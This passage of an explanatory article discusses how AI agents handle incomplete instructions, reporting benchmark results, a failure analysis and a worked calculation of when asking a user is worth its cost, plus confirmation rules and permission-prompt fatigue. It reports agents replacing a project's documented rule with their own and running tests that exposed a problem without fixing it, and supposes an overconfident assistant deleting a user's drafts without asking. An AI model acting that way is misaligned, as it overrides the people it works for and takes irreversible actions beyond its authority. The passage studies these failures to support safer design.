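They then built 64 tasks in which a simulated user doesn't know all the requirements, but the agent can discover each one from the files or by running experiments. GPT-5.6-Sol met every requirement on the first attempt in 64.1 per cent of tasks when the instruction listed them all, and in 10.9 per cent when it didn't. MiMo-v2.6-Pro, which did best on incomplete instructions, fell from 81.3 to 28.1 per cent. Across eight leading models, the success rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points.

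Agents met more requirements when told to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, rather than as the complete specification. This raised the average share the eight models met at the first attempt by 15.7 to 34.1 percentage points.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed runs on incomplete instructions. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a rule in the project's documents with one of its own and kept to it through later attempts. In another 21, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed the problem. These agents were not limited to a closed list of goals, and they had access to evidence against their reading of the instructions, but they still behaved much like an observer whose list leaves out the true goal.

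### When a question is worth its cost

A question takes up the user's time, and an agent that asks about everything may be slower than doing the work by hand. An assistant can compare the expected cost of asking with that of the best action it could take without asking:

value of asking = expected cost of the best action now − (cost of the question + expected cost after the answer)

If the result is positive, the assistant should ask. Suppose that, for the 30 old drafts, it can delete them, archive them or ask. Deleting drafts that the woman wanted to keep would cost her 300 minutes of rewriting. Archiving drafts that she wanted to delete would cost her 3 minutes, and answering a question takes 1 minute. If she always answers correctly, the expected costs in minutes are:

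| Probability that she wants to keep the drafts | Delete | Archive | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 240 | 0.6 | 1 | Archive |
| 50% | 150 | 1.5 | 1 | Ask |
| 10% | 30 | 2.7 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.25% | 0.74 | 3 | 1 | Delete |

Asking is best when the probability that she wants to keep the drafts is between about 0.33 and 67 per cent. Above that range, archiving them is better because it is easy to undo. If deletion could set her back only 5 minutes, the assistant should delete without asking whenever the probability is below 20 per cent. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested made almost no such adjustment for potential damage.

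This calculation doesn't protect the user from a wrong model, because it relies on the same posterior. The last row shows the assistant that saw three past deletions and wrongly assumed that she could have archived those drafts. At odds of 403 to 1, it calculates an expected loss of 0.74 minutes from deletion, so it doesn't ask her. But the past deletions were no evidence, so the correct probability is still 50 per cent and the expected loss is 150 minutes. If a wrong model produces the score, the same weakness affects methods that ask only when a score for ambiguity, uncertainty about intent or the expected benefit of a question passes a threshold. *CLEAT* (2026) uses such methods for comparison.

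Wrong answers also reduce the value of asking. Suppose the correct probability is 50 per cent, but 5 per cent of the times when she would want to keep the drafts, she says "delete" because she thinks they are backed up. If the assistant asks and does whatever she says, she loses an expected 8.5 minutes, compared with 1.5 if it archives the drafts without asking. A question that mentions the missing backup would be more useful than a simple request for permission.

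A fixed rule can help when the assistant's confidence is unreliable. Ji and colleagues suggest requiring confirmation before irreversible or far-reaching actions, and having the operating system block the most dangerous ones even if the model attempts them. Even the overconfident assistant estimates that asking before it deletes the drafts would waste only about 15 seconds. The rule also keeps the assistant within its authority, because predicting that the woman would agree is not the same as having her permission.

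The rule works only if people read what they are approving. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts. Many of those actions were probably fine, but someone used to approving them may also approve one that deletes her recordings.
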